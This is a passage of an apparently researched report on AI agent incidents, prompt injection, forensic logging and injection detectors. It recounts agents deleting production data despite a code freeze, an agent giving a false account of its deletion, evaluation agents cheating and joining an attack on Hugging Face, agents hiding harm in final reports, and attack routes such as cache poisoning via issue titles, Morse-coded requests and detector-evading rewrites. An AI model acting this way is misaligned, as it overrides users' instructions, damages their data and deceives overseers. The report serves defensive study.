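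Several analysts blamed the transfer on a decimal error, but the agent's creator, Nik Pash, said that the agent had lost its conversation in a crash, forgotten an earlier allocation of tokens and misjudged its balance. The true explanation matters for repairing the agent, but a limit on the size of gifts would have stopped the transfer in either case. A format check would not have stopped it, because 52.4 million and 52,439 are both valid numbers.

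Newer models may not make this particular mistake. Wang and colleagues tested five current models, and none repeated the overpayment in the main runs, although the older Llama-3.1-8B did. Across all ten of their rebuilt wrong-target cases, the researchers still saw harm in 17% to 21% of sessions, and none in otherwise identical sessions without the hazard.

#### When approval and instructions fail

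Human approval would not prevent every accident. In one reported case, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork reorganised documents that a user kept in iCloud, Apple's online storage. The files on the computer were empty placeholders. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. Someone asked to approve the deletion would have seen a full set of copies with the right names, and would probably have agreed.

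Wang and colleagues ran a rebuilt version of this case on two released products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Both lost the files in all three attempts. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not lose them when they tested it outside those products. Checking the result rather than the command could have caught the mistake, by comparing the size of each copy with the size of the document in online storage.

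Other accidents happen because the user's instruction disappears. One user told an assistant built on OpenClaw, an agent framework, only to suggest which emails to delete. When the conversation grew too long, the software shortened it and the instruction was lost. The assistant then deleted more than 200 emails. If the software had stored the instruction as a rule outside the model's context, it could have refused every deletion, even after shortening the conversation.

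Besides excessive agency and improper output handling, such accidents may fall under OWASP's misinformation entry if the agent acted on false information. According to Invicti, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom in their vote for the 2026 list, but it ranked near the top in OWASP's incident data. OWASP's explanation is that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action when an agent bases a tool call on it.

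## How often has prompt injection caused real harm, and what happened when it did?

Few publicly confirmed prompt injections have harmed anyone outside a test, although security researchers often demonstrate injections. Wang and colleagues found two among 72 agent incidents with real-world harm, and 62 of the 72 had no attacker.

| Type of incident | Total | No attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
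| Harm outside tests and demonstrations | 72 | 62 | 2 |
| Attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products | 89 | 1 | 76 |
| Vendors' own evaluations and reports of attack campaigns | 38 | 27 | 4 |
| All incidents in the catalogue | 199 | 90 | 82 |

Injected instructions are the most common root cause in the catalogue, at 41%. That figure mostly reflects what researchers choose to test, and the share of real harm caused by injected instructions is less than a tenth as large.

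The catalogue lists 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Over the same periods, incidents with an attacker increased only from 50 to 59. Wider use of agents probably explains some of the increase, and greater press interest in their mistakes may also contribute.

### How the incidents were found and labelled

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. An event qualified if an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal against a victim. Attacks on research prototypes did not count.

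The searches produced 253 incidents. Another agent compared each one with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own investigation or a researcher's disclosure. It confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, often to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of the two, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

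The researchers then removed incidents where the agent made no harmful decision, where its owner was malicious, or where reproducing the incident would require training a model. Of the 199 that remained, only 29 rely on news reports alone.

Two language models from different companies labelled each incident independently, and a third model decided between them where they differed. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with the attacker and root cause labels in all of them. When a model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents, its labels for whether there was an attacker matched the earlier ones in 66 cases. The six mismatches are a lot, given that only ten of the incidents had an attacker.

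The definitions also affect the count. When several causes applied, the models assigned the one closest to the agent's decision. A separate label, "untrusted component", covered tools and packages that were malicious or had changed after approval, so a poisoned tool description could be counted there even though it is also a prompt injection. But even if all ten incidents with an attacker involved injected text, injection would account for only 14% of the harmful incidents.

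### A catalogue with more attackers

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found a larger role for attackers. The registry holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. A generative AI system took the action in 336 of them, and 81 of those caused real harm. Of the 81, 44 were attacks seen in real use and 34 were failures without an attacker.

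The two catalogues differ in scope. The registry has a category for misuse, whereas Wang and colleagues left out agents with malicious owners. The registry also ends earlier, so it misses some of the recent accidents. The 44 attacks include some that used malicious components or ordinary software flaws, so not all of them are prompt injections.

Neither catalogue can give a rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions took place without an incident, and successful defences are rarely reported. The counts also depend heavily on who publishes. One security-research site was the first source for 75 of the registry's 336 records. Excluding those records raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding records from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect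 and how they classify it.

### Injections on public web pages

Researchers can look for attempted injections without help from victims by searching public web pages for instructions addressed to AI systems. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Software searched for well-known phrases, the Gemini model classified the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results.

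Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away, or notes meant to improve AI summaries. One sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. A small number aimed to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought these were mostly individual site owners' experiments or pranks, and saw little sign of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

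The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the page counts, so the absolute increase could be small. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search of web pages cannot find injections in emails or private documents.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. The additional cases came from targeted searches, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

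| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

An injection can have more than one purpose. The most common wording is an instruction to return random numbers. Only 157 injections contained destructive commands or similar attempts to disrupt a system. Thirteen were aimed at obtaining information, and most of those targeted the system prompt rather than a user's data.

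Site operators wrote roughly 81% of the injections in the web archive, and less than 2% came from visitors' comments. Much of what these searches find therefore comes from a dispute between websites and the companies that collect their content, and has little to do with crime.

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages and found that 66% of those available from a year earlier already contained an injection. This is compatible with the growth Google found, because Google measured only malicious injections. The researchers also started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so they could not count any that had disappeared before then.

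Both searches relied on familiar phrases, so they were more likely to miss attackers who avoid them. EchoLeak's email, for example, was worded like a request to a human colleague. The results are therefore better evidence about pranks and efforts to block AI visitors than about skilled attackers.

### What security companies have found

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found the same wording on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Shared wording is weak evidence of that, because site owners can easily copy a line from one another. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, 54 wordings account for 95% of all injections, most of them apparently harmless. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

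Zscaler reported finding malicious sites that impersonated legitimate services and contained injections aimed at AI agents. Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026) adds that Zscaler described two campaigns against coding agents, one of which used a fake website for a Python package that did not exist. It also reports that four of the 26 models Zscaler tested made a payment to the attacker's account. Both Zscaler and Hyrax are vendors, and the payments were made in a test, so they are not evidence of losses to real victims.

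Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) focuses on attackers who use AI to carry out break-ins, such as a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies. Because the AI in such a case is the attacker's own tool, the breach is not evidence that anyone has injected instructions into a victim's agent.

### From attempt to harm

An injection on a web page is only an attempt. A model complies if it follows the injection, and harm occurs if the model's action has a real consequence for someone. Much of the disagreement about how serious prompt injection is comes from comparing figures for different stages.

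| Finding | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12,075 injections at 1.2 billion web addresses | Attempt | Khodayari and colleagues |
| 32% more malicious injections in three months | Attempt | Google |
| Models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 summaries | Compliance | Khodayari and colleagues |
| 4 of 26 models made a payment in a test | Compliance | Hyrax |
| 2 of 72 harmful agent incidents | Harm | Wang and colleagues |

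The compliance figure of 1.6% comes from models that only had to summarise a page. They had no tools, so the worst possible result was a bad summary. The average also includes runs in which models received the server's complete response. Models followed only 0.2% of the injections in those runs, but about a quarter of the runs ended in errors, mainly because the text was too long. Six times, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

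### Cline's unauthorised release

Cline is a coding agent that runs in a code editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its makers set up an automated job in which Claude read and sorted new issues (bug reports and requests) on Cline's public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

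The job could read Cline's code but not change it. An attacker could get around this limit because the job shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. Claude's commands ran in the shell without being checked, so an injection in an issue's title could get Claude to run a command that tampered with the cache. The release job would then load the altered files, and it had access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

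Adnan Khan, a security researcher, first reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until he made the flaw public on 9 February. It then removed the job within half an hour and began to replace its credentials. One of these was a token for npm, a public registry from which developers install software. Cline deleted the wrong token and checked its work on a management page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

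Eight days later, someone used the token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change, apart from the version number, was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent framework, on the user's computer. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the token. It then checked every release since December and found no other unauthorised version. The company reported no theft of user data and considered the actual impact low.

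Cline has since stopped using AI to sort issues and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. When staff replace a credential, they now have to test that the old one no longer works.

Cline explains how an attacker could have used an injection to get the token, but does not identify an issue that contained an injection or a command that Claude ran because of one. Khan found signs of compromise in the nightly release job, which makes this route likely. The case is strong evidence that the design was dangerous, but somewhat weaker evidence that an injection succeeded.

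The case also shows how easily an injection can be left out of the statistics. The public security advisory, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), records a compromised token and classifies the case as embedded malicious code, but doesn't mention prompt injection or an AI agent. Kumar and colleagues have a record that appears to describe the same case. It is one of only five records involving real harm among their 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations.

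### The transfer that Grok relayed

In 2026, a trader used a post in Morse code to exploit xAI's chatbot, Grok. Grok relayed the message, and an AI agent sent billions of cryptocurrency tokens from a verified wallet. Wang and colleagues include the case in their catalogue, citing a report by the news site CryptoSlate that nobody had compromised the wallet's private key, the secret that authorises payments.

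The trader's public post was close to a direct injection for Grok, because it addressed the chatbot. For the agent that made the payment, the injection was indirect, because the request came through Grok. By then the message looked like Grok's own words rather than the trader's. Morse code would also get past a filter that searches for suspicious English phrases.

Protecting the key did not help, because the agent was allowed to make payments and used that permission. The system lacked a check on the payment itself. A size limit could have stopped the payment. A rule that only the wallet's owner may request a transfer could also have stopped it, provided the software traced the request to whoever made it.

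The trick may not work on newer models. When Wang and colleagues first rebuilt the case, none of the five current models repeated the transfer, although the older Llama-3.1-8B did.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies, with no attacker involved. The user had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent ran the commands that deleted the data while working on a task that seemed to require a change to the database.

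The code freeze was only an instruction. The agent had the credentials for the live database and, as Kumar and colleagues point out, did not need approval for each command. The reported cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. An injection detector would have found nothing, because no outside text was involved.

The agent also gave a false account of what it had done. The user made the incident public in a post, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. If the user had relied on the agent's account, it might have taken longer to find the cause.

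### Cases since then

The best-known later incidents that caused real harm resemble Replit's more than Cline's. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task.

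In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, an evaluation group that read the agents' messages, some agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. One opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials.

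Wang and colleagues count this as an incident without an attacker, since no person directed the agents. It is still hard to classify, because the agents acted on messages from other agents that had no authority over them. That is close to prompt injection, but none of the messages came from an outsider trying to take control.

In a December 2026 case, a developer in China found that error messages from Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool contained injected instructions for AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The instructions were to send the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions and list of tools.

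Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages, described them as a measure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning such prompts. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did, so this remains an attempt. A valid security certificate proved that the messages came from Alibaba Cloud, but even a trusted supplier's tool results can contain instructions that the user has not authorised.

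### Are harmful injections rare or overlooked?

Prompt injection may in fact have caused little harm so far. Google argues that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that injections used to be difficult and the agents they reached often failed to carry out the harmful action. Very few of the injections on public web pages are designed to steal anything. Accidents that involve no attacker do become known, so agent failures don't generally go unnoticed.

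However, injections may often disclose data, which is harder to notice than data loss. Data loss is the most common harm in the catalogue of Wang and colleagues, occurring in 32 of the 72 real-world incidents, while only ten involved disclosure. But in the researchers' demonstrations, 44 of the 76 injections disclosed data. If an injected email got the accounts assistant to send the company's supplier list to a stranger, the company would still have the list and might never learn that anyone else had it.

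The agent may not reveal the problem. EchoLeak's email instructed Copilot not to mention it. Agents also fail to report harm when no attacker has told them to hide it. In rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Victims can notice the harm without recognising that an injection caused it. When a catalogue lists an incident as having "no attacker", it means that the published account did not describe one. Such accounts seldom include the tool results that the agent read just before the harmful action, which is where an indirect injection would be. This omission matters most for the 21 incidents that the labelling models attributed to "unchecked authority", a label they used only when no other cause fitted. In the 23 incidents where the agent acted on the wrong target, it matters less because a shared database or a confusing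 file path often explains the error.

Injections are therefore most likely to go unnoticed in quiet data thefts and least likely to in dramatic deletions. Public reports alone are not enough to determine how many go unnoticed. A company could find out for its own agents by searching complete session records, including those of sessions where nothing seemed to go wrong.

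## What must be recorded for an injection to be visible afterwards?

Suppose the company's security team investigates the supplier list that the accounts assistant sent to an unknown address. The mail server's log records a message sent from the assistant's own account with valid credentials. The invoice database's log records a query that the assistant was allowed to run. Neither log contains an error, because neither system refused anything.

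Security logs work well for detecting unauthorised access, such as a login from another country with a stolen password. An agent that follows an injection uses its own permissions, so each action looks authorised. The evidence of the injection is in the text the model read before acting, which the mail server and the database never received and so could not log.

Teams can also search for the wrong kind of event. When an employee opens a file in Microsoft 365, the audit log records a file access. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, when Copilot reads the same file for the employee, the log records a Copilot interaction instead, so a search for file accesses alone would miss Copilot's read.

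### Which records to keep

Ezell and colleagues divide the information investigators need into three groups. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffolding. System documentation and access covers versions, settings, changes and the means to run the same system again. Tool information covers what each tool can do, how the agent got access to it and what state the tool was in.

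| Record | Group | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled context | Activity logs | Everything the model received before it acted |
| Tool calls with arguments and results | Activity logs | What the agent did, to what or whom, and what came back |
| Provenance of retrieved content | Activity logs | Which email, page or file a passage came from |
| Decisions of filters and approval steps | Activity logs | Whether a check ran, and what it or a person decided |
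| Memory writes | Activity logs | Whether text from this session could affect later ones |
| Model and configuration version | System documentation and access | Which model, system prompt and rules were in force |
| Identity used | Tool information | Whose permissions the agent used, and on whose behalf |
| Network traffic | Outside the three groups | Whether data left the company, and where it went |

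The assembled context is the most direct evidence of an injection, but systems rarely save it, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026). Investigators can try to rebuild it from other records, but the scaffolding may have shortened or left out some of that material before the model received it. For example, the OpenClaw assistant that deleted more than 200 emails had lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions without carrying them out. A record of the user's messages would still contain that instruction, so investigators would need the assembled context to see that the model no longer had it.

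The model's version matters because a provider can update a model without telling its customers. A team that tests the agent a month later may unknowingly test a different model.

Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories on EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that could leak company data, describe what happened but not why Copilot complied with the hidden instructions. It may have mistaken them for the user's request, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. They say investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences to find out.

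### A log for the accounts assistant

An invented log of the incident might contain these six lines, where "address-X" stands for the unknown recipient:

```
1  09:02:10  scaffolding   session 418 | user clerk-07 | account accounts-assistant | model 5.2 | configuration 52
2  09:02:10  scaffolding   input in-1 | from clerk-07 | "Work through this morning's messages"
3  09:02:31  scaffolding   read_mail | result in-2 | sender outside company | full text in stored copy 7731
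4  09:02:52  scaffolding   call c-9 | send_mail | to address-X | attachment supplier list
5  09:02:52  rule checker  call c-9 | format passed | recipient: no rule | approval: not required
6  09:02:53  mail gateway  call c-9 | delivered to address-X | attachment 212 KB
```

| Line | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which system acted, and for whom? | The team cannot rebuild the same setup or link the session to a clerk |
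| 2 | What did the clerk ask for? | The clerk might have asked the assistant to send the list |
| 3 | What outside text did the model read? | If someone deletes the email, any injection in it is gone |
| 4 | What did the assistant try to do? | The team cannot link the outgoing message to this session |
| 5 | Did anything check the call? | A missing rule looks the same as a rule that failed |
| 6 | Did the message leave the company? | The team knows only that the assistant tried to send it |

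The team can now search for address-X in the clerk's request and the stored email. If it appears only in the email, the email is a possible source. The team would still need further tests to prove that the model was following an instruction.

The log has no line for a memory write. This is reassuring only if the scaffolding records every memory write.

The label "in-2" is useful only because line 3 links it to a particular stored email. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined such labels in 64 recorded sessions of agents handling simulated bank accounts. In one session, an agent read a bill, paid the account number printed on it and cited "in-3" as its source. An investigator could see from the log that the bill contained the number but, without a table linking labels to records, could not establish that "in-3" meant the bill.

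The researchers gave the logs to two language models and asked them to identify the sources. In 28 cases, the answer depended on the missing table. One model, Sonnet, named a source anyway in 26 of them, and 22 of its answers were correct. The evidence it had did not support these answers, so even the correct ones were guesses. Both models gave more supported answers when they had the table. A company that uses a model to summarise its logs could therefore mistake a guess for a finding.

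### Records the agent cannot change

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends storage that only the agent's runtime can write to, and that either prevents changes to old entries or makes them detectable.

A log protected in this way can still be incomplete, because the protection covers only actions that were recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore recommends comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent does not write. Line 6 of the accounts assistant's log is such a record, provided all outgoing mail must pass through the gateway. If the gateway delivered a message that is missing from the agent's log, the agent's log is incomplete.

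Approvals also need a record independent of the agent. In Zhao's invented example, a firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat window, and the gateway shows that it was sent, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only that someone's account accepted something in the agent's own interface. The firm's policy required approval on the server, so sending the email violated the policy.

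Zhao also examined a draft standard for agent permissions from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not its arguments. A log that met only this minimum would show that the accounts assistant had sent an email, but not to whom.

### What products record

#### Microsoft's playbooks

In March 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for detecting and investigating prompt abuse. Its five steps are to find out which AI tools employees use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate and respond, and keep overseeing the tools.

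In its example, a finance analyst receives an email with a link to a trusted news site. The link ends with an instruction for AI systems. Browsers do not send this part of a link to the website, so the site's logs would not contain it. When the analyst asks an AI tool to summarise the article, the tool adds the full link to the prompt, and the hidden instruction biases the summary. The tool sends no data and changes no files, so there is no suspicious action to find.

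The instruction would appear in the original email and in the prompt that the tool assembled. Because the tool was unapproved, the company might know that the analyst used it but not have the prompt. Microsoft suggests comparing AI activity with the links and files involved. This could lead investigators to the email, but they would need the prompt to confirm that the hidden text reached the model.

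In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced a second playbook, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. In it, investigators establish who used the system and when, then what the system accessed, and only then consider alerts. TechInformed quotes the playbook's warning that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." This is more precise than the March playbook, which said audit logs provide a detailed trail of prompts.

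#### Copilot's audit records

According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry in Copilot's audit log identifies the user, the time, the application, the model and its version, and any agent involved. It also lists the files, emails and other items Copilot accessed, and records whether a policy blocked access to any of them and whether Microsoft's filter detected an injection in them. Prompts and answers appear only as ID numbers.

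These records could quickly show which emails Copilot had read before an incident. However, the injection flag appears only when the filter detects an injection, so an email like EchoLeak's, which got past Microsoft's detector, would leave no flag. The common fields also list the plugins Copilot used but not the arguments it passed to them, so investigators would need another log to find the recipient of an email sent through a plugin.

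A separate part of Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, can display the text of prompts and answers, but only with the right permissions and policies. A company that has not set these up may find out during an incident that it has the identification numbers but not the text.

#### OpenTelemetry

Many companies build agents from parts made by different suppliers, each with its own logging format. OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for telemetry, including records of model and tool calls. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording some details by default and others only if the developer chooses to.

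| Recorded by default, where available | Recorded only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|
| Name of the model that answered | System prompt |
| Number of tokens in and out | Messages sent to the model, and its answers |
| Name of the tool and number of the call | Arguments and results of the call |
| Name of the data source searched | Documents retrieved |

With the default settings, the accounts assistant's records would show that it read an email and then sent one, but not the text of the first email or the recipient of the second. These defaults work well for their intended purpose of helping engineers find slow or failing components, but an agent may follow an injection without slowing down or failing.

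OpenTelemetry leaves out content because of storage costs, privacy rules and the need to control who can read it. For live systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in separate storage and putting only a reference in the log, as in line 3 of the accounts assistant's log.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still changing. They moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Two products that both support OpenTelemetry may therefore record different details.

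### When entries are missing

A product may not keep every record it is supposed to. In July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. This could happen by chance, or a user could cause it by wording a request in a certain way. Another researcher had reported the problem a year earlier.

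Microsoft rated the flaw as important and fixed it by 18 August, but told Pistachio that it did not plan to notify customers. For Copilot activity before that date, an investigator cannot treat a missing entry as proof that Copilot did not access a file. Pistachio described only users' own requests, but an injection might have been able to suppress the entry in the same way.

The record of an agent's settings can have gaps too. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of change that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log in August and September 2025, although its documentation said it logged them. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, switched off the recording of its conversations and published the result without leaving a log entry. Anonymous users' conversations with the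 agent would not have appeared in the audit log either, because it records only users who have logged in.

Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. Datadog then found that two of them were again missing some or all of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem.

Sometimes the product creates audit records that never reach the security team. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot's audit records silently stop arriving if one subscription setting lapses. By default, one commonly used table covers only about 40% of the activity in Microsoft's audit log, and nothing in the data shows that the rest is missing.

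Datadog found the gaps by making each change itself and waiting 24 hours for the entry to appear. Other companies can use the same method. Someone could ask the accounts assistant to read a harmless test email and send a reply, then check that all six lines are in the log. Repeating the test after each update would catch a fault like the one that returned in Copilot Studio.

### What complete records cost

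A complete log of the accounts assistant would contain every email it had read, including suppliers' bank details. An attacker who broke into the log could steal all of this without manipulating the assistant.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing a hash of each tool call's arguments and results instead of the text. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text does. The company can use the hash to prove that the supplier's email is the one the assistant read, but only if it still has the email, because the text can't be recovered from the hash. Hashes therefore work better for the company's own documents than for web pages, which an attacker can change or delete after the attack.

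Logs can also take up a lot of storage, because the model receives the whole context again at every step. If a session has 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, saving the full context every time means storing 420,000 tokens, of which only 40,000 are new. The company can avoid most of this repetition by storing each text once and listing which texts the model received at each step. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such provenance links as the part of a log that takes the most resources to record and search at scale.

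Companies delete logs after a fixed period to limit cost and privacy risk. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a rule violation, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. Microsoft keeps audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days and charges for them.

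Thirty days can be too short a time to keep logs. In the Cline case, 58 days passed between the launch of the vulnerable job and the unauthorised release, so by then a 30-day log would have lost the first four weeks. An injection saved in an agent's memory may also outlast the log of the session in which the agent read it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions, even if nothing has gone wrong. Some evidence disappears much sooner than the logs, which affects what a response team should save first.

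The law does not yet settle which records companies must keep. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. As Zhao points out, the Act doesn't specify which records are needed to check a particular claim.

A model's reasoning text is harder to obtain. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. But the company using the model may be unable to see reasoning text that the developer has, and OpenTelemetry's records do not show it.

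Reasoning text could show that a model followed an instruction it found in an email. But it is not always an accurate account of how the model reached its decision, so it cannot replace a record of what the model read. An agent's own list of sources can also be incomplete. Yun and colleagues ran 54 simulated attacks while preparing their study, and four led to an unauthorised action. In all four, the sources the agent cited for that action did not include the document containing the injection.

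## Which signals point to an injection, and how reliable are they?

The accounts assistant's log is useful only if someone has a reason to open it. A company that runs 100,000 agent sessions a day can't read every log, so its security team needs signals to pick out the few worth reading.

| Signal | What it observes | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Incoming emails, pages and tool results | Text that resembles known injections | Unfamiliar wording |
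| Behaviour | The order of an agent's actions | Outward actions soon after outside text arrives | Harm that stays inside an answer |
| Provenance check | Where each tool-call argument came from | Outsiders' values in sensitive arguments | False details in a normal-looking document |
| Network traffic | Destinations and volumes | Data going somewhere unusual | Leaks through approved services |
| Decoys | Use of fake credentials or records | Theft that includes the decoy | Attacks that don't touch it |
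| Blocked outputs | Rejected tool calls and refusals | Repeated failed attempts | An attack that works first time |
| User reports | Results that people can see | Visible damage and odd answers | Quiet data theft |

An alert from any of these is a reason to open a session's records. Whether an injection caused the action is a separate question.

### Classifiers that read incoming text

A text classifier scores each piece of text that reaches the agent and flags anything above a threshold. The simplest kind looks for known injection phrases. When Google searched the public web this way, most matches were harmless research papers, educational posts and security articles that discussed injections. Google needed Gemini and human reviewers to filter these out. An accounts department would get similar false alarms from a bank's newsletter about AI fraud.

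The phrases are also a poor guide to intent. According to Help Net Security, Forcepoint searched for similar phrases and found instructions for a complete PayPal payment, while Google's matches included a request to tweet like a bird.

Trained classifiers have the same difficulty with harmless text about security. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors, including three that the researchers trained themselves. The best of those three had an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.988 out of 1 on ordinary test data. But it also flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts selected from public collections for topics such as security and system prompts. When the researchers reformatted prompts from their harmless test set, for example by wrapping them in the kind of structured data that tools return, it flagged 81%.

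Raising the threshold did not solve the problem, because the detector gave many of its false alarms near-certain scores. At every threshold that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher, all three detectors still flagged more than 10% of the 872 prompts. Training on extra harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written, but many remained on prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so ordinary email should produce fewer false alarms.

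*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on web pages. Most of the injections came from real websites, and each injected page had a clean copy, so a detector could not do well just by recognising suspicious topics. The table gives results for pages in HTML, the code used to write websites. The first column of figures is calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | Injected pages flagged | Clean pages flagged |
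|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is a small model that the researchers trained on other pages from the same collection, which gave it an advantage over the general-purpose models. Checking 100,000 pages with it would cost about $18, compared with at least $1,895 for the leading commercial models. Its false-positive rate rose to 7.4% when it read the pages as simplified text, so a company should test a classifier on text in the format its agent receives.

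A flagged page shows at most that someone attempted an injection, which the agent may have ignored. A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on injected pages and, separately, classify the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page as an attack when classifying it.

### Classifiers against attackers who adapt

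These detection rates are for fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues also tested an automated attacker that rewrote an injection after each failure, for up to 64 attempts. It targeted an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while BrowseSafe-Guard screened every page the agent read.

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. Once the attacker could rewrite the injections, attacks succeeded in 84.2% of the 1,024 tasks, compared with 93.6% when the agent had no detector. In 848 of the 862 successful attacks, the detector had let the page through. The detector still slowed the attacker down, as the success rate after eight attempts was 60.4% with it and 78.9% without it.

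*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar weakness in two public detectors. Rewriting attacks to evade them raised the share that Prompt-Guard-2 missed from 59% to 99%, and the share that ProtectAI-v2 missed from 65% to 87%. But the rewriting also made the attacks less effective. The original injections worked on the target model 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those rewritten to evade Prompt-Guard-2 and 19.8% for those rewritten to evade ProtectAI-v2.

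*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight published defences more than half the time. The paper recommends adding signals that an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as where a text came from. Rewording an email to the accounts assistant, for example, doesn't change the fact that a stranger sent it.

### How many alerts are real?

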